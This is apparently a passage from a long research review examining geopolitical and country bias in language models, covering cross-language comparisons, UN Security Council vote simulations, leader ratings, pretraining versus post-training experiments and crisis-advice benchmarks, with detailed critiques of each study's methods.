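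Refusals complicate the comparison too. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. In the original study, refusals went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost. A model that refused to discuss Xi in Chinese would have looked less favourable to him in that language, even though the refusal might suit his government. The newer test drops these questions, which avoids that mistake but may remove the most sensitive subjects.

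### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media explains the results for China, other countries with controlled media should show the same pattern. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of an official language. Arabic would fail this rule because it is an official language in more than twenty countries, so much of the Arabic text about Egypt may come from media that Egypt does not control. The sample included Thailand but not Cambodia.

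Researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and a model judge chose the more favourable answer in each pair. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, in which Reporters Without Borders scores countries from 0 to 100. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, while the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the national language. This may be because a free press publishes plenty of criticism of its own government.

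The pattern held with other measures of media freedom and when the researchers used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. When they used Chinese, it held for three of the four models. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same pattern for newer models, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's result is based on the two-thirds of the questions it did not refuse.

The result is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. Turkmenistan has one of the least free presses in the sample, but there is also very little Turkmen text on the web. A model that has seen little text about a government may describe it more vaguely, and vague answers contain less criticism. Developers may also do less post-training in Turkmen than in Swedish. And people in some of these countries may sincerely think well of their leaders and write accordingly. Asking the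 model more questions would not separate these explanations, because the comparison would still be between 37 countries, only ten of which are in the index's two worst categories.

Waight and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that models are more favourable to all governments in certain languages. In each of the 37 languages, they asked 16 questions about the United States and 14 about China, two placebo countries for which their theory predicts no pattern. Press freedom did not predict the answers about the United States, but answers about China tended to be more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom than in English. Perhaps the controlled press in those countries reprints Chinese news or follows a government that is friendly to Beijing. But text in those languages could also be less critical of authoritarian governments in general, in which case the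 cause would be broader than each state's promotion of itself.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies alone could prove the claim. They rely on the studies together, including an experiment in which they trained a model on state-scripted text.

### Issues from the other country's press

Comparing languages alone does not show how much a model's slant depends on who built it. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger varied both the language and the developer. They drew 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, and inserted each into 100 writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. They used three framings and two languages, which gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each response as favourable, neutral or unfavourable towards the issue.

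The shares they published give these stance indices, on the usual scale from −1 to +1:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.50 | +0.27 | +0.36 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.54 | −0.19 | +0.08 | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.36 | +0.44 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3 | −0.36 | +0.57 | −0.18 | −0.36 |

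All four models, from 2024 and 2025, were much more favourable on the China issues when prompted in Chinese. On the US issues, Chinese prompts made the two Chinese models less favourable but the two American ones more favourable. Lim and Röttger conclude that prompting in Chinese makes models favour China and disfavour the United States, but the American models' totals do not show the effect against the United States.

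The labels may explain part of this. They record a text's stance on an issue, which is not always its stance on the country. For example, one of the "US issues" is the strengthening of ties between China and Russia in opposition to the United States, and a text that approves of this is unlikely to be pro-American. This issue was among those on which the two American models' answers differed most between languages.

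The choice of issues also affects the level of each score. Issues taken from American news include cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs, and one would expect few texts on these to favour China. An index of −0.50 in English is therefore weak evidence of a slant against China. The change from −0.50 to +0.27 is better evidence that language affects the score, because the issues are the same in both columns.

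To compare the effects of language and origin, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of labels differ:

JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

P and Q are the shares of each label in the two sets, M is their average, and H is entropy. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical. It averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so language had a slightly larger effect overall. Language mattered more on many of the China issues, and the model's origin mattered more on most of the US issues. Origin covers everything that differs between the developers, including pretraining data and post-training, and this study cannot separate their effects.

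### Simulated votes in the Security Council

None of these comparisons shows which answer is closer to the truth. Choi and colleagues tried to supply a standard using 722 records of UN Security Council resolutions, including each member's vote. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3 on the five permanent members, which can veto resolutions. These models are small or old for a 2026 benchmark.

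In the test with the firmest standard, countries' real votes, each model voted as a given country's representative on 66 resolutions that had failed. The scoring amounts to counting a vote in favour as +0.5, an abstention as 0 and a vote against as −0.5, then subtracting the country's real vote from the simulated one. If Britain voted against a resolution and the model voted in favour, Britain scores +1. A positive total means that the simulated votes were more supportive overall than the country's real votes.

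| Country | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Russia | −30.0 | +1.8 | −4.8 | +1.5 |
| France | +17.2 | +19.0 | +17.0 | +13.5 |
| United Kingdom | +20.2 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +13.2 |
| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |

These scores only partly fit the overall pattern of the five tests, in which the models portrayed China and Russia as too obstructive. In this test, only GPT-4o-mini made China look more obstructive than its record, while the other three models made it look more cooperative.

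The positive scores for the Western members may also come partly from a general tendency to vote yes. For example, if a country voted for 30 of the 66 drafts, abstained on 16 and opposed 20, a model that always voted yes, regardless of the country, would give it a score of 16 × 0.5 + 20 × 1 = +28.

A further check on ten elected members, including Japan, Brazil and Ghana, suggests that such a tendency exists. GPT-4o-mini's votes for them were too favourable by an average of about 0.19 per resolution, compared with 0.27 for the three Western permanent members. The gap between those figures is a fairer estimate of special treatment than the totals in the table, but it is still rough because the elected members rarely voted against anything, which left less room for the model to err in their favour.

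### Is it biased to expect a Russian veto?

One test asked models which country would have vetoed resolutions that had actually passed. Mistral Small named Russia about 584 times out of roughly 650, Llama 3.3 442 times and Qwen3 351 times. GPT-4o-mini named the United States most often, 394 times, compared with 240 for Russia. Choi and colleagues count each answer as a lean against the country named, because none of these countries had opposed the resolutions.

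That reasoning is hard to accept. The prompt includes the fact that somebody cast a veto, so the model has to name a country and can't achieve the supposedly unbiased score of zero for all five permanent members. Russia, counting the Soviet Union's votes, has cast more vetoes than any other member, so someone who knows nothing else about a draft should name Russia. Choi and colleagues' own standard is actual conduct, so the reference point should be each country's share of past vetoes on similar subjects.

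The counts can't show whether a model exaggerates Russia's record. A model that gave Russia a 40% chance of having vetoed each draft, and every other member a smaller chance, might name Russia every time. A better test would record the probability the model gives to each country, using drafts that a single member actually vetoed. Researchers could then check whether Russia cast the veto in about 40% of the cases where the model gave it a 40% chance.

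A similar problem affects the headline test. The researchers gave each model a failed draft and its voting record and asked for neutral headlines, then measured whether these more closely resembled headlines written to show a country as supporting the draft or opposing it. They treat equal resemblance to both as unbiased. In all four models, headlines leaned towards opposition for Russia and support for France. But if Russia vetoed the draft, an accurate headline should resemble the opposition headlines. The average differences were small, at most about 0.04 on a measure of text similarity.

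### A baseline with judgments of its own

In the last two tests, the models gave opinions. In one, they had to choose which of two permanent members was more "irresponsible" or "uncooperative" in each of eight Council functions. In the other, they had to produce rankings by contribution, or by worst conduct, on subjects that the researchers grouped into seven categories. These questions have no official answers, so Choi and colleagues built a reference ranking from votes on failed drafts. A vote in favour earns +0.5, an abstention 0 and a vote against −1.

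In this baseline, opposing one draft cancels out support for two, and supporting any draft counts as good conduct. But one state may oppose a draft because it would excuse an invasion, while another supports it for that same reason. States can also write drafts that they know a rival will veto, and each veto would lower the rival's score.

The next step has a larger and less visible effect. Choi and colleagues multiply each vote by a factor that depends on *s*, the share of drafts on the subject that the country helped to write. A vote in favour is multiplied by 1 − s, because supporting one's own proposals is partly self-interested. A vote against is multiplied by s. (A minimum keeps either factor from falling too low.)

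Suppose that two countries each support five drafts and oppose five, all equally relevant to the subject. One helped to write 50% of the drafts on it and the other 10%. Their scores are

5 × 0.5 × 0.5 − 5 × 1 × 0.5 = −1.25

5 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 5 × 1 × 0.1 = +1.75

The votes are identical, but the country that proposed more gets a negative score and the one that proposed less gets a positive score. A permanent member that rarely drafts anything can cast vetoes with little consequence.

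The resulting baseline puts China first in six of the seven categories, including human rights, where the United States comes last. Any model that ranks China below first on human rights counts as leaning against China. A few dozen votes on failed drafts are a narrow record of a state's human rights conduct because they leave out how it treats its own people.

Three of the four models ranked China below its baseline position in all seven categories, and the other did so in six. Three ranked the United States above its baseline position in all seven, and the other did so in six. Much of this apparent bias would appear even if the models ranked the five countries at random, because a country that starts in first place can only move down. Random ranking would put China below its baseline position in about 5.2 of the seven categories and the United States above its own in about 4.8. The models'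 answers are more consistent than that, so they do contain a real pattern.

### Rival accounts and ratings of leaders

Salnikov and colleagues compared models' answers with the positions of governments. They collected 109 historical events, each involving two of four countries: the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event they wrote a neutral description and one account from each side, and asked four models which side's account was correct. The models could also answer that both were equally correct or both were wrong.

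On events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time and the Chinese one 19%. The Russian model GigaChat-Max also favoured American accounts, choosing them over Chinese ones 71% of the time and over Soviet ones 64%. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, most often called the American and Chinese accounts equally correct, but chose the American one in 31% of cases and the Chinese one in 21%. These models therefore did not consistently favour the country where they were developed.

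The sample includes only 14 events between the United States and China, each tested three times. No one independently judged which account of each event was more accurate, so a model that chose the American account may have correctly chosen the better-supported one. The researchers wrote some of the accounts with the help of language models, so one side's accounts may also have been better argued.

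A second experiment labelled each account with its country and then swapped the labels. The share of answers that called both accounts wrong rose to 43% for GPT-4o-mini and 76% for Llama 4 Maverick, apparently because the views no longer fit the countries named. When the prompt told the models that they were Chinese patriots, all four chose the Chinese account at least 92% of the time. A company could therefore override any preference a model had from training by putting such an instruction in its chatbot.

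For *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), Chang, Weener and colleagues asked four models directly for ratings of six world leaders in March 2025. The models rated each leader from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on several areas of policy. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral did, but it consistently rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, higher still. Mistral, a French model, did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and China rose when the questions were in Chinese, which is consistent with the comparisons between languages.

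DeepSeek rated China more favourably here than the other models did, but it did not favour China over other countries. It rated Taiwan and Japan highest.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether favouring a leader makes a model more likely to accept falsehoods about him. They told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourable to be towards a leader, on the same scale, and asked how far they agreed with false statements. Agreement with flattering falsehoods, such as a claim that Vladimir Putin had knelt before Xi in Moscow, rose steadily with the assigned favourability. Agreement with hostile ones, such as a story that Xi was under house arrest during a coup, usually fell as favourability rose, but much less sharply in GPT-4o. In DeepSeek, it hardly changed for Xi and Macron.

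Chang and colleagues suggest that safeguards against abusive content suppress attacks on leaders more than flattery. If so, flattering propaganda would pass through models more easily. But the experiment used only one statement of each kind per leader, and the researchers told the model how favourably to view each leader. A model told to admire Putin may agree that he rides bears only because it is following that instruction. The results do not show that a preference acquired in training would have the same effect.

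### Where the two kinds of test agree and conflict

In both kinds of test, a model's answers about a country depend on more than the country's conduct. The two kinds also give roughly similar results for GPT-4o-mini in English. It was mostly unfavourable on the China issues in Lim and Röttger's test, favoured American accounts of history over Chinese ones, and portrayed China as more obstructive than its voting record shows. The evidence that models favour their home country is mixed. GigaChat-Max favoured American accounts and Mistral did not rate Macron especially highly, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China of the nine newer models. V4 Pro is more than a year newer than the DeepSeek model that rated Macron above Xi, and there are no comparable results for such recent models on the votes, historical accounts or leader ratings described here.

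Comparisons between languages suggest that answers in Chinese are too favourable to China, while the Security Council benchmark suggests that models are too critical of it. Both could be true of the same model. Suppose a model's answers average −3 in English and +1 in Chinese, on a scale where 0 is a fair reading of China's record. The Chinese answers are 4 points more favourable to China, so a reader may conclude that they need correcting. Measured against the record, however, the English answers are further from 0. A developer who made the Chinese answers match the English ones would close the gap but make the model less accurate.

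Neither test can settle this alone, but a researcher could combine them. The UN publishes Security Council resolutions in six official languages, including English, Chinese and Russian. The researcher could have the same model simulate the same votes in each language, then check which language's answers were closest to the real votes.

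## How training text and post-training each shape the preference

A model's preference for one country over another could come from its pretraining text, from the example answers and ratings used in post-training, or from both. Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree. Waight and colleagues argue that governments influence models through the training text, while Bladon and Bent argue that the preference comes from post-training.

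Earlier work had mostly attributed slant to the training text. Yang and Roberts (2021) argued in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that Chinese censorship affects language software by weakening Chinese Wikipedia and strengthening Baidu Baike, a rival encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publication and that developers use as training text. Feng and colleagues (2023) further trained language models on politically slanted text and found that the slant carried over into the models' behaviour on contested topics.

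### Adding state news to a finished base model

Training identical large models from scratch with and without Chinese state text would cost too much, so Waight and colleagues trained an existing base model, Meta's Llama 2 13B, on additional text. Its original training data contained very little Chinese, so it probably included almost no Chinese state news.

They prepared three collections of Chinese text. The first held news articles that the government had probably scripted. The second held unscripted articles from the same 46 newspapers, each matched to a scripted article by broad topic, year and length. The third held general web pages of similar length from CulturaX, excluding pages that overlapped noticeably with the state texts. All the newspapers are under state control, so comparing the two news collections shows what the scripts add to ordinary Chinese news.

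Training on each collection ran for 1,000 steps of 64 examples, and the researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps, or 6,400 examples. Each example held at most 512 tokens, so the first saved copy had trained on at most 3.3 million tokens of new text, compared with about 2 trillion in Llama 2's original pretraining.

To save computing power, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, each adapted table of weights becomes

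W′ = W + BA

where W is the original table, B has only 32 columns and A only 32 rows. If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it holds about 26 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 328,000, or 1.25% as many.

A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so each saved copy then received the same light post-training on 6,706 example instructions and answers, nearly all in English. The baseline was Llama 2 with this post-training but no added Chinese text. Each model answered 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether that answer or the baseline's was more favourable to China.

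After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two collections raised the rate less. Results for all three are on the project's website, in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*.

The researchers also published some of the answers the models gave after training on 64,000 examples. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline and the model trained on general web pages both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news called China's political system a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy. Not every answer followed this order. When the models were asked whether local elections are fair, only the one trained on unscripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval.

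The effect was strongest for questions about China asked in Chinese, weaker in English, and much weaker for questions about other countries. Among the other languages tested, it was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing shares many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the training text. The main results held when the researchers used an even smaller correction, with 8 columns and rows instead of 32, and when they repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B.

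This is the best evidence that state text can cause a model to favour a state, because the researchers controlled what text each model received. But it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The state text came at the end of pretraining, and later examples tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. A commercial developer would normally mix such text with the rest of the training data. Llama 2 was also a small model that had trained on little Chinese text. A model that has already trained on billions of Chinese pages, including some that criticise the government, may change less.

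The 80% also overstates the effect of scripting. Training on general Chinese web pages made the model more favourable too, so some of the increase comes from Chinese text of any kind. The scripted and unscripted articles may differ in more than authorship, because the researchers matched them on broad categories such as "business and finance" or "local politics".

Post-training also affected the result. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the example instructions and answers translated into Chinese, the effect of all three collections shrank. The examples had the same content, little of which concerned Chinese politics. Commercial developers use far more post-training data, in many languages, which could further weaken the effect of the pretraining text or strengthen it.

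### Comparing a corpus with the model trained on it

Ceron and colleagues studied models whose training data is public, so they could compare each model's opinions with text from its normal training. They asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They wrote each statement in six wordings and paired each wording with 12 different instructions. Each model answered every version 30 times, giving 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers to give each model a position from −1 to +1 on eight policy issues. Ceron and colleagues then correlated these positions with the corpus stance index for the same issues.

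| Model | Data compared with it | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 base | Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 base | Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
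| Pythia | The Pile (pretraining) | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The OLMo 3 base model's opinions already match its corpus closely, and the correlation rises only slightly in post-training. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match is in place by the end of pretraining.

However, a correlation measures only whether the model's stances vary with the corpus's from issue to issue, not whether the stances are the same. Suppose a corpus has stances of −0.4, 0 and +0.4 on three issues, a base model has −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and its chat version has +0.4, +0.6 and +0.8. Both models correlate perfectly with the corpus, even though post-training has moved the chat model towards support on every issue. A high correlation at every stage therefore doesn't rule out a large effect of post-training.

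The four pretraining corpora take very similar positions, correlating with one another at 0.96 on average. The correlations between models and corpora are therefore not specific to the text each model learned from, and Falcon's opinions would probably match Dolma 3 almost as well as they match Falcon's own corpus. The post-training data leans the same way, and its example answers lean significantly further than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues. If both stages push a model in the same direction, a correlation cannot separate their effects. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

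Xu and colleagues found weaker correlations in two chat models from the first OLMo generation. The models' opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases correlated with those in Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63, so Dolma's leanings account for about a third of the variation in one model's opinions and 40% in the other's. They found no significant correlation with the post-training data. But the opinions of GPT-4o, Gemma and Llama 3 also correlated significantly with those in Dolma, although OpenAI and Google do not disclose their models' training data. The most likely explanation is that large web corpora resemble one another.

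Neither study asked about preferences between countries, and even Ceron and colleagues' "open foreign policy", the closest issue, does not measure them.

### The same model before and after post-training

In May 2026, Bladon and Bent directly tested models' preferences between countries. They compared base and chat models from seven developers, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The Western models were Mistral 7B from France, and Llama 3 8B and Gemma 4 8B from the United States. The Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Baichuan 2 7B, 01.AI's Yi 1.5 9B and Zhipu's GLM 4 9B.

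The researchers wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, ranging from border skirmishes to export controls. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A blames a navigation error, and B says the intrusion was deliberate. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and had each model choose which country acted more justifiably.

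A model might choose A because it comes first, so every pair appeared in both orders. If a model favours A by 1.0 log-odds when China is A and by 0.2 when China is B, its score for China is (1.0 − 0.2) / 2 = +0.4, and the bias towards A cancels out. The scenarios were also balanced by role, with the country named first as the aggressor in some versions and the defender in others.

Each scenario came with a second question, about which country acted *less* justifiably. A model that favors China should name China in answer to the first question and its opponent in answer to the second. If it names China both times, it may just be more likely to produce that answer regardless of the question. Bladon and Bent based their main results on the 31 scenarios in which the score changed sign between the two questions in at least 70% of model-language combinations. Lowering the threshold to 50% gave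 them 75 scenarios, and the effects kept the same direction.

The scores below are for English prompts, and a positive number favours China.

| Chinese-made model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's change is by far the largest, at 3.06 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 21 (e^3.06). The paper's abstract gives the shift as 18-fold, but that figure is the chat model's final odds (e^2.91) and does not account for the base model's slight lean the other way. The three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04 in log-odds.

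Six of the seven developers' models therefore moved in the direction expected from the developer's home country. If both directions were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time, so the pattern could easily be chance. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032. Both tests include two doubtful cases. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.0004, so its score means very little. GLM's base model behaves so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some post-training. Without those two families, neither test would give a significant result.

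"Home direction" also overstates the change in the Western models, which only became less favourable to China. Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 for France in English and favoured it only when the prompt was in French. The Western models were also least negative about China when its opponent was the United States, which would be unexpected if post-training had made the two American models favour their own country.

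Bladon and Bent checked the chat models' scores by having the models explain their reasoning in one or two sentences before choosing. The last column below shows the published averages as approximate shares.

| Chat model | Score without reasons | Score after giving reasons | Answers that chose China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −2.77 | −3.27 | 25% |
| Llama 3 | −0.96 | −0.52 | 50% |
| Gemma 4 | −1.01 | −4.65 | 29% |
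| Qwen 2.5 | +2.91 | +0.84 | 52% |
| Baichuan 2 | +0.17 | −0.37 | 44% |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.72 | −0.38 | 49% |
| GLM 4 | −0.10 | −2.47 | 48% |

Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and it chose China only about half the time. The two figures are compatible. For example, if Qwen favours option A by 3.00 when China is option A and by 1.32 when China is option B, its score for China is +0.84, but it answers A both times. A user who reads only the answer would see no preference for China. GLM's preference grew stronger instead, going from nearly neutral to strongly against China.

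Bladon and Bent point out that the direction of the score stayed the same for six of the seven models, but its size depended heavily on the format. They gave this test only to chat models, so it is unknown whether post-training also moves models that give reasons first in the home direction.

Waight and colleagues found further evidence of the developer's influence when they compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in Chinese and in English. DeepSeek was also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, while GPT-4o was more favourable to the United States, Britain and Germany. The language of the prompt cannot explain these differences, because both models answered in the same language. But like other comparisons between developers, this one cannot separate the effects of pretraining data from those of post-training.

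### Is it "not the data"?

The title of Bladon and Bent's paper attributes the bias to "the humans, not the data", but post-training also uses data, some of which may not come from people. The paper does not establish which part of post-training causes the change or whether any developer intended it. Bladon and Bent note that training a model to be helpful or harmless could change its judgments of countries as a side effect.

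The argument that the preference does not come from the pretraining text relies on the base models' low scores, especially Qwen's. Qwen's base model gave 99.8% of its probability to the two permitted answers, so it clearly followed the format. But a model that picked a letter without using the story would do the same, and averaging the two orders would bring its score close to zero. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have made an existing preference visible to their test. One way to check whether the base model uses the story would be to ask it, in the same format, about something the story states outright, such as whose aircraft crossed the border. If it often answered incorrectly, its neutral score on blame would be weak evidence that it had no preference.

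The base models' scores are also not quite neutral. All six besides Mistral's are below zero. GLM's is −1.47, and the other five are between −0.47 and −0.15, which means odds of between 1.2 and 1.6 to 1 against China. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below zero, all six would fall on the same side only about 3% of the time, so chance is a less likely explanation for this pattern than for the link between post-training and the developer's home country. The six models are not independent, because they probably learned from much of the same web text. But if that text leans slightly against China, the models would be expected to share a small lean.

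The effect of language also suggests that training text shapes the preference. All seven base models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81 log-odds and by 0.32 on average. The average for the chat models was 0.52, but the difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance. So at least part of the language effect that Waight and colleagues attribute to training text seems to exist before post-training begins. The translations may confound this result, because Bladon and Bent had Claude translate the scenarios into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, and a base model may continue such a text as Xinhua would.

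In another test, Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen's chat model most favoured "Zhaodong" and least favoured "Bretherland", while Mistral's preferred Bretherland. It is unlikely that anyone wrote post-training examples about Bretherland. The models must have connected the names with Chinese and English, and they would have learned most of what they know about such names in pretraining. Even if post-training created the preference, it relied on associations from the earlier text. (Zhaodong is also a real city in northeastern China, so that name is not a clean test.)

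The choice of scenarios matters too. Each story had to make sense with any country in either role, which ruled out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Bladon and Bent recognise that Chinese developers' preferences are strongest on such subjects. Chinese state media also repeats fixed official positions on them, so pretraining text is most likely to have an effect there. A base model could be neutral about an invented airspace dispute and still repeat the government's account of Xinjiang.

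### How far the studies disagree

The studies differ in what they varied and in what they asked the models to do.

| Study | What varied | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Waight and colleagues | The added pretraining text, with the same post-training | Answered open questions about politics |
| Ceron and colleagues | Nothing; they compared existing models with their data | Agreed or disagreed with policy statements |
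| Xu and colleagues | Nothing; they compared existing models with their data | Gave opinions on US court cases |
| Bladon and Bent | Whether the model had received post-training | Chose a side in invented disputes |

Waight and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, so any difference between them had to come from the added text. Bladon and Bent compared models that had the same pretraining, so they could detect only the effects of later training. The two results are compatible, since added text can change a model's answers about China and post-training can also change which side a model takes in a dispute.

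The sizes of the two effects are not comparable either. A win rate of 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1 or log-odds of 1.39, measures how often a judge found one model's answer more favourable than another's, while Qwen's 3.06 measures how far a single model's preference for China over other countries moved. A model could also praise China's political institutions and still blame China for an invented skirmish.

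It may not even be possible to divide a preference into a share from the text and a share from post-training. Imagine four versions of a model, with scores in log-odds for China:

| | Ordinary post-training | Post-training that favours China |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0 | +2 |
| Text with added state news | +1 | +5 |

The state news adds 1 with ordinary post-training but 3 with the other kind, so the effect of the text depends on the post-training and has no single true value. Waight and colleagues' results with Chinese instructions suggest that real models behave somewhat like this, although in their case the change in post-training made the effect of the text smaller.

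The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in Bladon and Bent's title. Post-training greatly changed how one model, Qwen 2.5, answered a forced choice between countries, and it probably changed several other models' answers by smaller amounts. The Llama 2 experiment shows that pretraining text can also create a preference. No study has measured how much each stage contributes to the preferences of a current commercial model.

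### What staged checkpoints would show

Bladon and Bent suggest repeating their test on a model such as OLMo, whose developer has released a copy from each stage of training. Post-training usually has several stages. In OLMo 3, the model first learns from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and then from reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Comparing only the base and final chat models treats these stages as one step.

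*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options across intermediate copies of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct. The preference stayed flat while the model trained on example answers, then jumped when it trained on pairs of answers. A related OLMo model, built for long reasoning, went through the same stages without developing the preference. Its pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs ranked answers in conversations. Training on pairs therefore wasn't enough to create the preference, and the content of the data probably made the difference.

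Other kinds of bias develop differently. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measures bias in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at four stages of training. The total share of bias roughly doubled to 35.8% after training on example answers, then rose to 46.2% and 51.5% in the next two stages. Shallow bias accounted for most of the growth, while deep bias stayed close to its pretraining level. These totals do not separate out preferences between countries.

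*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) includes a test closer to geopolitical slant, which measures how often a model finds a stereotyped sentence about a nationality more probable than a less stereotyped one. A rate of 50% would mean no preference. In a small OLMo 2 model, the rate was 56.5% after training on example answers and stayed between 56.5% and 58.3% in the later stages. These figures start after that training, so they don't show what changed between the base model and the first chat model. The test also measures stereotypes about a country's people rather than preference for its government.

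To study country preferences, a researcher could run Bladon and Bent's scenarios on every OLMo 3 copy, in English and Chinese. If the score jumped after training on pairs of answers, the researcher could search those pairs, which are public, for disputes between states, then repeat that stage without the relevant pairs. If the jump disappeared, those pairs had caused it. If it remained, the training may only have made the model better at expressing a preference it already had.

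OLMo comes from an American institute and learned mostly from English text, so results from it can't explain why Qwen favours China. But a researcher could test Qwen without any intermediate copies from Alibaba, by giving its base model the same light, general post-training that Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2. If the resulting chat model also scored near +2.91, Alibaba's post-training would not be needed to explain the preference, which must already have been in the base model. If the score stayed near zero, and the model could now answer simple questions about the story correctly, that would be much better evidence for Bladon and Bent's account than the base model's score.

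## Country bias in models' threat assessments and crisis advice

Bladon and Bent asked models which of two countries had acted more justifiably. A government that consulted a model in a crisis would have other questions too. After the first morning of shooting at the temple, for example, Thailand's foreign ministry might have wanted a judgment of how dangerous Cambodia was, a prediction of whether it would attack again within a week, and advice on whether to strike back. A model could be biased against Cambodia in one of these answers but not in the others.

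Predictions, judgments and advice also need different reference points. Researchers can check predictions against later events, and judgments against a standard of equal treatment. Advice is the hardest to assess, because two countries in the same dispute may have good reasons to act differently if one has a stronger army or a nuclear arsenal.

### Advice on the use of force

The main test of how crisis advice varies by country comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, and the data company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. A quarter of the scenarios dealt with escalation, and the rest with intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario referred to countries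 as "Actor A" and "Actor B", which the researchers replaced with real countries to produce 66,473 questions. For each question, the model had to pick one of two or three actions.

In the two-option escalation scenarios, one option was always to use force. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it more than 40% of the time overall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o chose it about 15% of the time. The first three models recommended force to the United States and Britain in more than half the cases. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia.

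The models also generally recommended intervention, which included disaster relief as well as sending troops, less often to China and Russia. Gemini's rate differed by more than 10 percentage points between Russia and Britain. However, the models were generally more likely to advise China, Russia and India than the United States and Britain to stay out of an agreement, break one or leave it unenforced, although every model recommended cooperation to all five countries more than 75% of the time.

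Jensen and colleagues draw no strong conclusions from these differences, and the choice of opponents is a good reason for caution. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the old border or send troops into the disputed area. The published pairings set the United States against Mexico and China against Russia. If a model recommended troops to the United States but not to China, the difference might simply reflect that Mexico is less able to fight back than Russia. The researchers repeated the analysis using only scenarios that applied to all five countries, and the results barely changed. This excluded the treaty scenario, which has no British version, but the countries may still have faced different opponents in the remaining scenarios.

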